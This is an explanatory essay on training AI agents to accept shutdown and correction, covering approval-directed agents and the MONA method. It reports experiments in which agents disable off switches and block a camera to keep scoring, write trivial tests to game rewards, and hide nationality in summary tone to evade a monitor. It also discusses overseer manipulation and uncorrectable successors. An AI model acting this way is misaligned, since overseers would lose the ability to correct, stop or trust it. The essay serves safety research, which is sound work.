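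The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89.06% of runs with both tiles active and in 92.19% with only the legitimate tile active. These figures are about as high as they could be, since the tile gave its command only 90% of the time. No other kind of agent accepted shutdown in more than 9.38% of runs. The veto matters because the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the legitimate tile in about 80% of runs when it was the only one active.

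The comparison is harder to interpret because the agents with the 128-point reward had evidently not learned which behaviour scored highest. They could have earned four times as much by shutting down as by reaching the goal, but they refused shutdown in at least three-quarters of runs. Before the main training, the agents had practised only with actions that refused shutdown. The transformed agents then received a bonus every time they chose to accept, while the others were rewarded for accepting only when they were actually shut down. The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn the transformed goal easily, but weaker evidence that a large reward for shutdown would fail with more training.

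In the other test, agents collected fruit in a grid and earned 1 point for each piece, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agents accepted the change in 97.67% of runs and never refused it, while ordinary agents refused in 94.78% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces per run, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. This time, a large reward of 64 points for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation, with agents accepting the change in 96.41% of runs. The reward worked less well where fruit was scarcer.

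Both tests used small grids and simple networks, and Hudson says the method still needs testing on large language models. An agent that has learned to always accept rarely refuses, so it has less evidence about what refusing would achieve. Hudson suggests having the agent learn from steps with no request, where accepting and refusing lead to the same results.

In the first test, Hudson wanted the agents to disable the illegitimate tile, and the transformed agents generally did. A real designer would have to decide in advance which channels are legitimate. Suppose a night guard sees a robot doing something dangerous and pulls its plug, but the designer has listed only the official stop button as legitimate. The robot can't refuse to lose power, so its forecast includes the risk of being unplugged, and it has the usual reason to guard the plug.

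The transformed agent also chooses its actions as if it will refuse every request, so it has no more reason than a utility-indifferent agent to write a routine that stops its machines. Hudson thinks the original goal can include keeping people informed and being safe to shut down. This would help, but the designer would then be relying on the goal that people might need to correct.

Hudson also proposes letting the agent veto requests made to any agent it builds, and to any that those agents build in turn, so a request would take effect only if the whole line of predecessors accepted it. The agent would then have less to lose by building a successor that people can correct. It would also lose points for building one that they can't, and the designer would have to list the actions that count as doing so. If the listed actions are much more useful than the permitted ones, the penalty has to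 be large. Hudson warns that the agent will then give up nearly that many points to build an uncorrectable successor in a way that the list technically doesn't cover.

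## Training agents on an overseer's scores for actions

Instead of listing forbidden actions in advance, a designer can have a person rate each action as it comes up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2014 under the name of approval-directed agents. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

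$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}[\,\text{overseer's rating of } a\mid h\,]$$

The overseer considers an action's later consequences when rating it, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. If the coffee robot is three steps from the kitchen, the overseer rates a step towards the kitchen above standing still, so the robot sets off even if it considers only the rating of its next action. Cutting the off switch's wire might also help the coffee arrive, but an overseer who wants a working switch will give that action a low rating. The robot leaves the wire alone because it gives no weight to the ratings it could earn later by staying on.

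An agent like this takes an action only if the action looks good to both the agent and the overseer. In chess, it would play moves that the overseer thinks are good and pass up a better one that the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected mistakes to do less harm. An overseer who barely looks at the options would get an agent that does sloppy work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the problem from the people who could fix it. This argument is convincing for careless ratings, but less so for ratings with a consistent bias that the agent could learn to exploit.

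The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. Suppose the overseer instead gives 10 for a safe crossing, 9 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse. Driving across then has an expected rating of about −0.1, so the agent takes the detour.

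An overseer may need help to judge a clever agent's actions. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* suggests having other AI systems of similar power look for objections, or listening to two agents argue for different actions. *Policy Alignment* describes a related kind of AI that does what people would want given their own beliefs, so it drops a plan that people expect to go badly even if the AI expects it to go well.

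### Passing no reward back

Reinforcement learning usually makes an action more likely if reward follows it, even many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains a system on an overseer's ratings without passing later rewards back to earlier actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ should maximise

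$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Under MONA, it should maximise

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The first expression adds the reward for this step to the discounted rewards for all later steps up to the last one, *T*. The second keeps the immediate reward, $r^I$, but replaces the later rewards with approval, $r^A$, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The researchers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train as usual.

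MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A system hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designer wouldn't want. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the high score separately, such as disabling an off switch and then using the extra time to collect points. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. An ordinarily trained agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward.

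### Three tests

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The solution's score depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed.

Ordinary training taught the model to make its own tests trivial. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, and it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, Farquhar and colleagues found that the models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by thorough tests that the models hadn't written.

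In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, Filan (2025) pointed out that it isn't obvious why MONA should have helped here, because a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought a human overseer would have a vague sense that ten identical tests are odd. MONA removes the reward for making the next step easier, but something else has to make the model prefer good tests.

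In the second test, the same kind of model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Another model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model got nearly every decision right, which was possible only by using nationality. It wrote warmer summaries for one nationality than for the other, and the monitor rarely detected this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA got about 70% of decisions right, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

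The monitor mattered less than the researchers had expected. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They suspect its earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third test used a simple program on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent scored 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the run if it detected a box going in. The agent could push in both boxes if it first used one to block the camera. This test is the closest of the three to an off switch, because the agent scores more by disabling the device that would stop it.

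In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original team's released data to calculate how often agents exploited the camera. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of runs, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. When Farquhar and colleagues trained the agent on rewards from more steps ahead, it blocked the camera more often.

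This was an easy case for the overseer because the approval already contained the right answer: it was calculated from how well a policy that pushed in only one box would do from each position. Heath replaced this calculation with two small statistical models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. We can't tell from this result whether imperfect approval would keep a competent agent safe.

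Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction, where they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to work together to keep prices low. The agents tried this but didn't settle on it, so MONA had no hack to prevent.

### What the agent gives up

MONA doesn't maximise the total measured reward, so it will usually earn less of it. This was an advantage in the first two tests, because the measured reward was wrong. Where the reward is right, the agent may miss strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, and they think MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

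Filan thinks this example exaggerates how much performance would be lost. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they wouldn't have played it. He says people can often come to appreciate a program's strange opening moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts 200. He suggests testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

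There is some reason to expect the program to do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the result an expert would achieve from the next state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he can recognise a good proposal he wouldn't have thought of. But in 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

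### Influencing the overseer

MONA still gives the agent a reason to get a high rating for its current action by any means available. If an overseer gives 6 for an honest report and 7 for a flattering one, a one-step agent writes the flattering one. Now suppose the agent's only alternative to the honest report is to give the overseer a gift, which scores 5 today but raises tomorrow's rating from 6 to 9. A far-sighted agent gives the gift, because 5 + 9 is more than 6 + 6, while a one-step agent writes the honest report.

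The timing of the overseer's rating also matters. Christiano considered an agent that predicts the overseer's later judgements, and he expected it not to try to manipulate them. But he noted that those judgements depend on what the agent does now. An agent that used this fact could pick an action because it would change the overseer's mind. Collecting the rating before the agent acts, as Hudson does with rewards, would prevent this.

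The description of an action could still mislead the overseer. A commenter on Christiano's proposal predicted that an agent that tests every possible plan on a simulation of its overseer would find one that brainwashes him into approving. One reply was that an agent searching through single actions could find only single actions that do this, and that the overseer should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. A smarter overseer is less likely to be manipulated, but this is hard to arrange if the agent is more capable than any person.

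Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has argued that long-term scheming can return if an overseer scores actions by imagining where they will lead. In an example that Filan takes from him, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a plan that the overseer would reject if he understood it.

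Lindner accepts that such behaviour could earn the highest possible approval, but doubts that training would produce it, because the early steps of a hack will usually look strange to people and earn less approval than ordinary work. Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic case in which an AI happens to make a slightly intoxicating chemical. Its overseer imagines taking the chemical, feeling good and approving, so he approves now. Training then pushes the AI towards stronger chemicals in small steps. Lindner replied only that this seemed unlikely.

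They agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees a good result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees the bad method will refuse. Lindner thinks people rarely foresee only the result, but a designer who asks a better forecaster for help could. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market on the loan decisions, in which traders notice the hidden clues about nationality and bet on a high score without telling the overseer why.

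The same difficulty arises when an AI creates a successor. Filan describes an AI that launches another program or sets up a company to pursue some target. The overseer can correctly predict that the program or company will reach the target, even without knowing how. In the earlier example of an AI moving a company's records, an overseer might approve launching an unattended program because it will deliver the records, without asking whether anyone can stop it. Filan considers a rule against approving such launches, but points out that even talking to friends can lead other people to work towards a goal. Lindner agrees that designers have to avoid this kind of approval, and says his team has no general method for avoiding it.

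Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on results. In the loan task, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, so the hack returned even though no later reward reached the first step.

Approval based on an accurate forecast of later scores also gives a one-step agent a reason to disable its off switch, as any score based on forecast outcomes can. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, that MONA recovers the best policy for the original reward when the overseer has perfect foresight about that reward. To protect the switch, the overseer has to disapprove of tampering even when it would lead to a higher score.

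Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether the overseer can see why an action would help, without checking what it leads to. In a discussion of the method, one participant suggested relaxing this slightly by showing the overseer the screen after each click. If the agent was supposed to book a table at a restaurant and the overseer carelessly approved a click on the menu, the overseer could then approve going back. This would prevent many silly errors, but whatever the agent puts on the screen could affect its rating.

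### Planning that training didn't reward

MONA changes which actions training rewards, but it doesn't directly control how the trained system chooses its actions. Language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model trained one step at a time might similarly plan several steps ahead.

In a forum post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe how this could go wrong. A model could reason about its own goals and construction, then choose an action that commits its later selves to a course that serves those goals. MONA doesn't reward this, but the goals a model ends up with needn't match its reward, and the models that do best in training might also be the kind that think this way. They consider this a reasonable concern, but not inevitable. Lindner told Filan that MONA mostly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards,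 rather than unwanted goals that a model acquires in some other way.

A hack can also begin by accident, if the first step of a long scheme earns high approval for some other reason. Training will then reinforce that step, and the agent may need to look only a little way ahead to find the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for these schemes, but because it can happen, they cannot prove that MONA rules out such schemes.

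One MONA experiment shows that the method can remove a bad habit as well as avoid creating one. The agent started out always blocking the camera on the grid, and MONA trained it to push in a single box instead. This worked because the agent kept blocking the camera during training, where doing so earned less than the intended behaviour. If a model behaved well throughout training and tampered with its off switch only afterwards, the overseer would have no tampering to mark down.

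None of the MONA experiments included a request to shut down, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps. Published tests of shutdown in deployed models, including *ShutdownMod*, have found that some models don't always comply. To test whether MONA would help, researchers could train two copies of a model on a long task that an off switch might interrupt, using the same ratings for both but training one with MONA and the other in the ordinary way. They would also have to vary whether the overseer notices tampering, because an overseer who reliably gives it low scores could deter both copies.
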